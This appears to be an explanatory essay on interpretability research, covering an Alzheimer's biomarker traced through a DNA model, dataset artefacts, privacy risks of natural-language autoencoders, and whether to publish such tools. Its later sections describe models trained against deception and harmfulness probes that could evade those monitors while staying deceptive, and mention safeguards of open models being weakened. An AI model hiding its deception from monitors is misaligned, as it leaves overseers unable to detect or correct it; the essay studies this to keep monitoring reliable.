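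*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect unfamiliar concepts in other strong models. The researchers could identify human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a different chess model, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may hold ideas that people lack, or they may have discarded information the model no longer needs.

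### A signal for Alzheimer's disease in blood

Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, built Pleiades, a model of human DNA and its methylation, the small chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes a cell uses. The largest version has 7 billion parameters. It outperforms models trained on DNA sequence alone, according to *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* (2026).

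Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente used Pleiades to process such fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and Prima Mente trained a classifier to distinguish them from the others. The data contained more than 30 billion fragments, but the relevant sample size for judging whether the result holds in other people is 81.

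Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes how the two companies investigated the classifier. They first trained probes, which are small models that predict a known quantity from the classifier's activations. These predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its place in the genome less well. The probes' accuracy shows what information the activations contain, but not whether the classifier uses it.

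The researchers therefore trained an SAE on Pleiades and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. Cancer researchers already study fragment length, but the result surprised the team because earlier work on Alzheimer's had pointed to methylation.

To test the idea, they built a much simpler model without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They then repeated the selection of measures on 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 that were selected at least 90 times. They tried the resulting formula on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

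The results below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Measures in the simple model | AUROC in the second cohort | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
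| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some signal, but with 25 people, its true performance could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap a lot, so the claim that length generalises better is tentative. *MethConvTransformer* (Qu, Li and Zhao, 2026) reports that a methylation model did generalise to an independent cohort. That model used methylation from brain and other tissues, so the result doesn't contradict Goodfire's, but it is a reason not to dismiss methylation.

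The simple model scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease. Goodfire sees this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a model that had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's data would also fail on a different dataset, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Software found the nine features and selected the 11 measures. People chose regions of the genome that matter in relevant cell types, recognised that the features tracked length, and drew on cancer research to decide which measures to try. Someone who already suspected that length mattered could have run the final test without looking inside Pleiades. Interpreting the model gave the researchers a reason to try length first, which Goodfire calls "hypothesis triage".

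Goodfire's promotional page *Life Sciences* calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The company's research post calls the work an early proof of concept, which fits the evidence better.

The same promotional page describes interpretable predictions for all 4.2 million genetic variants in ClinVar, a public archive of variants and their links to disease. Goodfire claims state-of-the-art accuracy on 839,000 of them. Such a database could help doctors interpret unclassified variants. But agreement with existing classifications tests only the predictions, not their explanations, so it isn't yet evidence of a discovery.

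### From the model to the patient

A finding has to pass three kinds of test before it helps anyone, and passing one says little about the next.

| Question | How to test it | AlphaZero | Alzheimer's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the model use the signal? | Change the signal and see whether the output changes | Vectors separate preferred lines from rejected ones | Attribution points to fragment length, without a reported test that altered the lengths |
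| Is the signal real in the world? | Look for it in new data and rule out other causes | AlphaZero's strength suggests that its ideas are sound | One small cohort supports it, and the biological cause is unknown |
| Does it help people? | Compare outcomes with and without it | Grandmasters matched more of AlphaZero's moves, but nobody measured their results in games | Not yet tested |

The second question is easy to answer in chess, because anyone can play out a position with a strong program to see who wins. Biology has no equivalent test, so researchers would have to find out why fragment lengths differ in Alzheimer's, perhaps by studying how affected cells die and how their DNA breaks up.

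The third question is also harder to answer than an AUROC suggests. A test with an AUROC of 0.84 might catch 80% of patients and clear 70% of everyone else. If half of 1,000 people tested had the disease, it would give 400 correct positives and 150 false ones. If 1,000 people were tested at a general practice and 50 had the disease, it would give 40 correct positives and 285 false ones, so only 12% of its positives would be correct. Even an accurate result helps only if it leads to better treatment or planning.

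Earlier Alzheimer's tests show how long this can take. In Alzforum's *Are Alzheimer's Blood Tests Ready for Primary Care?*, the neurologist Gil Rabinovici recalls that brain scans for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the disease, took 20 years to win approval. Blood tests for another protein, p-tau, went from a first paper in 2020 to serious discussion of use in primary care by 2024. Fragment length is just starting this process, and Goodfire said in January 2026 that validation in larger cohorts was under way.

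### When the signal comes from the dataset

An explanation can be completely faithful to the model and still mislead a scientist, because the model may have learned something about how people collected the data. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might predict Alzheimer's for this reason.

Suppose a study has 40 patients and 40 healthy volunteers. The patients give blood at distant clinics, and 30 of their samples reach the laboratory a day late, compared with 10 of the volunteers' samples. Blood cells that break down in the tube release their own DNA, which changes the mix of fragment lengths. A model that classified every late sample as Alzheimer's would be right about 30 patients and 30 volunteers. Its AUROC would be 0.75, close to the 0.78 for fragment length, without detecting any sign of the disease.

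The explanation "this model relies on fragment length" would be true, and it would pass any test of whether the label fits the feature. Altering the lengths would change the diagnosis, as the explanation implies. The mistake of treating fragment length as a sign of disease would appear only when someone compared patients' and volunteers' samples that had all arrived late and found no difference in length. A second cohort might not reveal the mistake, because its patients' samples might also have travelled further than the volunteers'.

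Goodfire tried to limit such effects by ranking each person's measurements across regions of the genome instead of using the absolute values. Ranking removes changes that affect every region equally, but not changes that affect some regions more than others.

A biologist who announces that Alzheimer's alters fragment length because of an artefact like this has reported a false discovery, and other laboratories may waste years on it. The same explanation is a valuable warning to a hospital about to buy the test, which can then check how staff handle the blood before relying on the result.

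In 2015, Rich Caruana and co-authors described a well-known case in which a model trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals gave these patients more intensive care, not because asthma protects against pneumonia. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule the model had learned.

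A pipeline that lists what a medical model relies on may be most useful when the list includes something embarrassing. Researchers who only want discoveries have little reason to report such results, although the next team to use the same data would benefit from them.

### Who gains from a finding

The companies have gained first. Goodfire raised $150 million in early 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and discoveries in medicine help it sell its tools. According to Goodfire's *Customer Story*, Prima Mente needed to narrow down the signals its model might be using to validate them and move towards approval by the American drug regulator. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente also hopes to design treatments itself. In March 2026, Prima Mente won $1 million for a related project, a platform for simulating experiments on cells (AD Data Initiative, *Alzheimer's Disease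 Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions*, 2026).

But the finding also depended on people who gave blood, doctors who diagnosed them, and scientists who had worked out what fragment lengths mean in other diseases. The donors have a reasonable claim to learn what researchers found and to get affordable access to any resulting test. Whether they can insist on either depends largely on the consent forms they signed, and a form written for dementia research may not mention a commercial model.

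Interpretation can make these claims harder to reconcile. While the signal stays inside a 7-billion-parameter model, patients who want the test depend on the model's owner. Once somebody reduces the signal to 11 measurements, any laboratory that can sequence the fragments could try the test. That would be good for patients, but it gives the owner less to sell. American patent law offers limited protection, because the Supreme Court's 2012 *Mayo* decision made it hard to patent a natural correlation used in diagnosis. A company that has paid for the interpretation may therefore prefer to keep the most useful details secret, even though other scientists need them to check whether the signal is real.

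## Deciding what to publish

A company may keep a medical finding secret because it wants to sell a test based on it. People who build interpretation tools may also want secrecy because others could use the tools to do harm. But secrecy prevents outsiders from examining and correcting the tools, or from using them to find faults in models.

### Harmful uses and the evidence for them

People have already used interpretability findings to weaken the safeguards of open-weight models, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments on one such model.

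The evidence that these tools can infer private traits comes from tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context indicates it. They also ran an NLA on real users' conversations, but only to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested.

Researchers have shown that the tools can steer a model, but using them for covert persuasion or censorship is mostly still a proposal. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude in which it had strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge so often that the steering was obvious. An advertiser or a government would want weaker steering that users didn't notice.

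NLAs could make this easier to set up, because the operator would only have to edit a few sentences. So far the results are unreliable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" to alter a rhyme, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes produced lines like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation completely, instead of nudging it, had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

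Anyone who runs a chatbot also has simpler ways to bias it. Chinese developers train their models to avoid subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa after someone changed its instructions. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its instructions, but steering doesn't change those instructions. Users would have to notice the bias in the answers, ideally by asking an unmodified copy of the model the same questions.

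Interpretability has also helped people build more capable models, though it is hard to say how much. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) mentions two capabilities papers that cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will come next.

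The best-known case is H3, which came out in December 2022 as an alternative to the usual form of attention. Its designers used small recall tasks, including one based on induction heads, to work out what earlier alternatives were missing. For a text of n tokens, the computation required grows as n² for attention and as n log n for H3. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens therefore multiplies the computation by 100 for attention, but only by about 13 for H3.

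H3 influenced a later design called Mamba, and companies such as Nvidia and IBM have since combined Mamba layers with attention in their own models. The effect has therefore lasted, but only part of it is due to induction heads, because H3 also built on several years of work unrelated to interpretability.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes the larger claim that studying attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". It counts engineers' informal analysis as interpretability, which makes the contribution look bigger. It also treats such improvements as a reason to do more of this work, whereas Hobbhahn and Chan see them as a possible downside.

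### What an NLA can reveal about a user

A model may infer a good deal about a user to answer a question, and most of this never appears in the reply. An NLA turns some of it into sentences that a company can store, search and pass on.

A company that already has the conversation usually gains little from an NLA, because it could ask an ordinary language model to read the text and guess the user's occupation. But Bazzani and Mossing's test on native languages showed that an NLA can sometimes reveal a trait that a direct reading would miss.

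The bigger change is for anyone who has activations but not the conversation, because NLA explanations sometimes quote the original text word for word. A company that deletes its users' messages but keeps the activations for research can no longer assume that nobody can read them. Companies should protect stored activations as carefully as the conversations they came from. This matters most for open models with a public NLA, since anyone who obtained leaked activations could try to read them.

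Reading many conversations is also affordable. Sampling 50 tokens from a conversation, as in the study of test awareness, would produce about 25,000 tokens of explanations. At $1 per million generated tokens, a company could process a million conversations for about $25,000.

A company that stores an NLA's text can combine weak guesses about a user into a fairly reliable profile. Suppose the text is right 70% of the time about some yes-or-no trait, and its errors are independent from one conversation to the next. If the company goes by the majority of nine conversations with the same user, it will be right 90% of the time, and with 25 conversations it will be right 98% of the time.

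This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and often they won't be. If a user's ordinary writing contains misleading cues, like those that made Opus 4.6 treat a user as a Russian speaker, the model may make the same mistake in every conversation. The company would then have 25 wrong readings that agreed, and it would probably be more confident in them than in a single reading.

### How data protection law would treat these readings

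The EU's GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments. An NLA's guess about a user is therefore personal data if the company can link it to that user, for example through an account. Using such guesses to evaluate people's characteristics would be profiling under the regulation.

Stricter rules apply to data that reveal someone's health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Gender and occupation aren't on that list, but the Court held in 2022 that data can fall under the stricter rules even if the sensitive fact has to be inferred, and in 2023 that the fact doesn't have to be correct.

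An audit could easily run into these rules. For example, an explanation of the conversation about suicide and self-harm that ended in Russian could reveal something about the user's health. A claim that the user is "really" a Russian speaker could reveal ethnic origin, even if the claim is false. To keep such text linked to the user, a company would generally need explicit consent or another specific exception, such as the one for scientific research.

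Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used ordinary conversations from users who had opted in to training. The GDPR requires consent to be specific to a purpose, so if Anthropic relied on consent, whether it covered this use would depend on what the company had told those users. Counting signs of test awareness is much less intrusive than building profiles, but the explanations may mention personal traits regardless of what the researchers are looking for.

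European users could ask for a copy of the readings linked to them, and in many cases could have them corrected or erased. It can be unclear what to correct. If an English speaker's record lists Russian as her first language, it is wrong about her but may still be right about how the model treated her, which is what an auditor wants to know. The Court said in *Nowak* that accuracy depends on the purpose of keeping the data. This suggests that the auditor could write that the model appeared to treat the user as a Russian speaker, and make sure that nobody copies this into her customer profile as a fact.

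California's privacy law also covers inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general said in 2022 that people can generally ask to see such inferences even if the business generated them itself.

Auditors can avoid many of these problems by using invented conversations. To test whether a hiring model detects gender, they could write pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If they need real conversations, they can remove the account details first, avoid linking conversations to each other, and keep only totals. They may only need to know that the NLA's explanations mentioned gender for 12% of the applications, and the company can then delete the explanations.

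### Training a model against its explanations

A developer might also use a detection tool in training, penalising the model whenever the tool finds signs of deception. The penalty falls if the model becomes less deceptive, but also if its activations change so that the tool no longer recognises the deception. In the second case, the model is still deceptive and the developer can no longer use the tool to detect it. In a March 2025 essay, Mowshowitz called training against oversight tools "the most forbidden technique".

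*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports experiments in which both outcomes occurred. The researchers used probes to detect properties such as harmfulness. The simplest kind gives an activation h the score

z = w · h + b

where training sets the weights w and the number b. A positive score means that the probe detects the unwanted property. At each token, the model under training receives the penalty

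loss = max(0, 1 + z)

A score of 2 gives a loss of 3, and the loss reaches zero once the score has fallen to −1. The penalty doesn't specify how the score should fall. (A second term discourages the model from changing its answers to ordinary requests.)

With a fixed probe, the loss went to zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests. Their average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step to keep up with changes in the activations, harmfulness fell substantially.

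Updated probes also made another model, Qwen3-14B, more honest. The researchers measured how often its answers under pressure were consistent with beliefs it had stated earlier. This score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with no loss of general ability. The researchers seem to have chosen the best version of each model using the same 100 prompts they used for scoring, which would make the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

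The models trained against harmfulness did not learn to refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their replies to harmful requests, and many of the other replies were broken text. When a user asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model treated "bomb" as a cooking term and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The recipe is harmless, but a developer who looked only at the harmfulness score might think the model had learned to refuse. The honest answers, by contrast, were coherent and often challenged a false premise directly.

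The most important result for auditors is that new probes still worked after training. Their AUROCs were 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, about the same as before. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) also found that retraining probes afterwards restored high accuracy.

These findings are relevant to a disagreement among safety researchers. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) argues that developers need better ways to specify what they want, such as that a model should do something for the right reasons. He supports research into training on activations, but worries more about probes that developers keep retraining than about fixed ones, because a model trained against a changing probe might end up with activations that no probe can easily read. This didn't happen in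 the 2026 experiments, but they used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the researchers leave open what stronger training would do.

Commenters on Nanda's post objected that auditors need a detector that nobody has trained against. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 models are deceptive and a detector catches 80% of those. If the developer uses it only for audits, 4 deceptive models go undetected. Now suppose the developer trains against the detector, and 10 of the 20 stop being deceptive. If no detector can recognise the other 10 afterwards, all 10 go undetected, which is worse than not training. If a new detector still catches 80% of them, only 2 go undetected. Training leaves fewer undetected deceptive models as long as the new detector catches more than 60% of the remaining 10.

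The published experiments used probes, not NLAs. An NLA's text would need a grader to turn it into a reward, which would give the model another component to exploit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that running an NLA on every token of a large training run would take too much compute. A developer could still run it on a sample. Any developer who uses an NLA in training should keep at least one different tool out of training.

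### The debate over openness

Hobbhahn and Chan's basic case for publishing is that making AI safe is probably hard enough to need many people, who can't build on work they haven't seen. Publication also lets newcomers into the field, brings researchers recognition, and makes them check their work more carefully because others will criticise it.

Their main worry was that the same understanding can help people build more powerful models. They found few cases where it had, but this didn't reassure them much, because they suspected that interpretability wasn't yet good enough to help much with either safety or capabilities, and that it would become more useful for both together. They also expected a few findings to have most of the effect, so someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about whether to publish a major one.

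Hobbhahn and Chan mention a further risk, "leaking the alignment test set". If safety researchers publish their best tests for deception, developers may train models to pass them without removing kinds of deception that the tests don't cover. The two therefore advise keeping some tests in reserve.

They propose matching the audience to the risk. Researchers would first share a fundamental insight about how networks work with a few trusted people. Detection methods usually carry less risk, and another example of a known kind of mechanism carries very little. They recommend caution by default because nobody can take back a finding once it is on the internet.

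Researchers have disagreed about how widely to share interpretability research. Nate Soares wanted a large community that shared its research internally and kept it from everyone else. Neel Nanda thought secrecy would hold the field back, and that researchers should instead mostly avoid projects that would be harmful to publish. Stephen Casper made a similar point, adding that many interpretability methods make models less capable, which is a reason to publish them.

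In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's essay, one reader doubted that anyone can separate safety research from capabilities research, comparing them to the nuclear reactor and the bomb, which came from the same physics. Another quoted the writer 1a3orn's argument that interpretability tools improve through use, as thousands of people report faults and make small changes. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

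The NLA's short history fits 1a3orn's argument fairly well. Within months of its release, outsiders had measured its errors, tested its reward and proposed a replacement. Sharing it privately would have produced some of this work, but probably only from people Anthropic already knew. The argument is weaker for a discovery that improves models directly, because competitors can use it at once and have little reason to report what they learn.

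By 2026 part of the debate had moved from publishing to selling. Critics objected that Goodfire might help leading developers train models on the models' own internals. Nanda doubted that Goodfire planned to do this, partly because he thought a large developer could do the work itself. Goodfire has since agreed to examine OpenAI's models during training. That agreement makes the critics' concern less hypothetical, though the public descriptions of it don't establish that OpenAI will train against what Goodfire finds.

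### A procedure for deciding

Someone who has built a tool should begin by naming a likely user and the harm that user could do. For example, "a company running a chatbot on an open model could profile its customers' health" is specific enough to check and points to possible safeguards, while "bad actors could misuse this" is too vague to act on.

The next step is to ask what that user can already do. If an ordinary language model can produce nearly the same profile for less money, publishing the tool adds little harm. How soon someone else will publish something similar also matters. If that will take six months, holding the tool back prevents at most six months of the added harm and also loses six months of the benefit.

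The builder should next consider how much the tool would help people who defend against harm. This depends on who would use it to find faults, whether they have access to the models that matter, and whether they could act on what they found. A tool that detects a problem nobody can fix may still be useful, but less so than one that leads to a repair.

The builder can then choose among four options.

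| Option | What outsiders get | When it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full release | The method, the code and every trained tool | The tool adds little harm to what people can already do |
| Release for open models only | The method, the code and tools for models that are already public | A tool for a closed model would expose its weights or its users |
| Controlled access | Use of the tool on the builder's machines, after approval | A small number of known people can do most of the defensive work |
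| Delay | Nothing until a stated date | Someone is preparing a safeguard that will take time |

When the builder is unsure, it is usually better to start with narrower access, because access is easy to widen later and almost impossible to narrow. A delay needs an end date, or it may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

The builder of a reliable deception detector should probably control who can use it. Developers could train models against a public version, and a small number of auditors could do most of the useful testing. The builder could still publish the detector's error rates and let outside researchers verify them.

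### The decision to release NLAs

Anthropic published the NLA method, the training code and trained NLAs for several open models, but did not release the Claude NLAs. It says only that it published these to support further development and let other researchers gain practical experience with the method. The assessment below is this author's own, and Anthropic may have weighed other things.

The likely users of the released NLAs are researchers, auditors of open models, and companies that build products on those models. These companies could do the most harm, by profiling or steering their customers. But they can already read their customers' messages and steer a chatbot with its instructions, so the NLAs make these abuses only slightly easier, except where someone has the activations but not the text.

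Keeping the method secret would also have gained little time, because Chalnev developed a very similar system at about the same time, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had described a comparable design in 2023, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Many university laboratories could afford to train an NLA for a medium-sized model, so publishing the method but withholding the trained NLAs would mainly have inconvenienced people with smaller budgets, including students and independent auditors.

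The release helped defensive work by letting outsiders discover how often the explanations are wrong. NLAs are also mainly a detection method, the sort of work that Hobbhahn and Chan considered less risky. They are less likely to inspire a new architecture than the work on induction heads was, because they don't reveal the algorithms a model uses.

The main remaining risk is that developers of open models will train against the public NLAs, which Anthropic can no longer prevent. But the release also lets independent researchers find out whether such training fixes a model or only changes the NLA's descriptions of it. It would be better to learn this from a small open model than from a leading commercial one.

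Publishing the Claude NLAs would have given away something close to Claude's own weights, because both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model. Even a large benefit to auditors would hardly justify that, so releasing NLAs only for open models was sensible.

Anthropic could keep the weights private and still give approved auditors remote access to a Claude NLA. If the auditors used invented conversations, no customer's data would be involved. Anthropic would have to pay for the computing and accept that outsiders might publish embarrassing explanations, some of them false. These are real drawbacks, but they are much smaller than those of exposing the weights.
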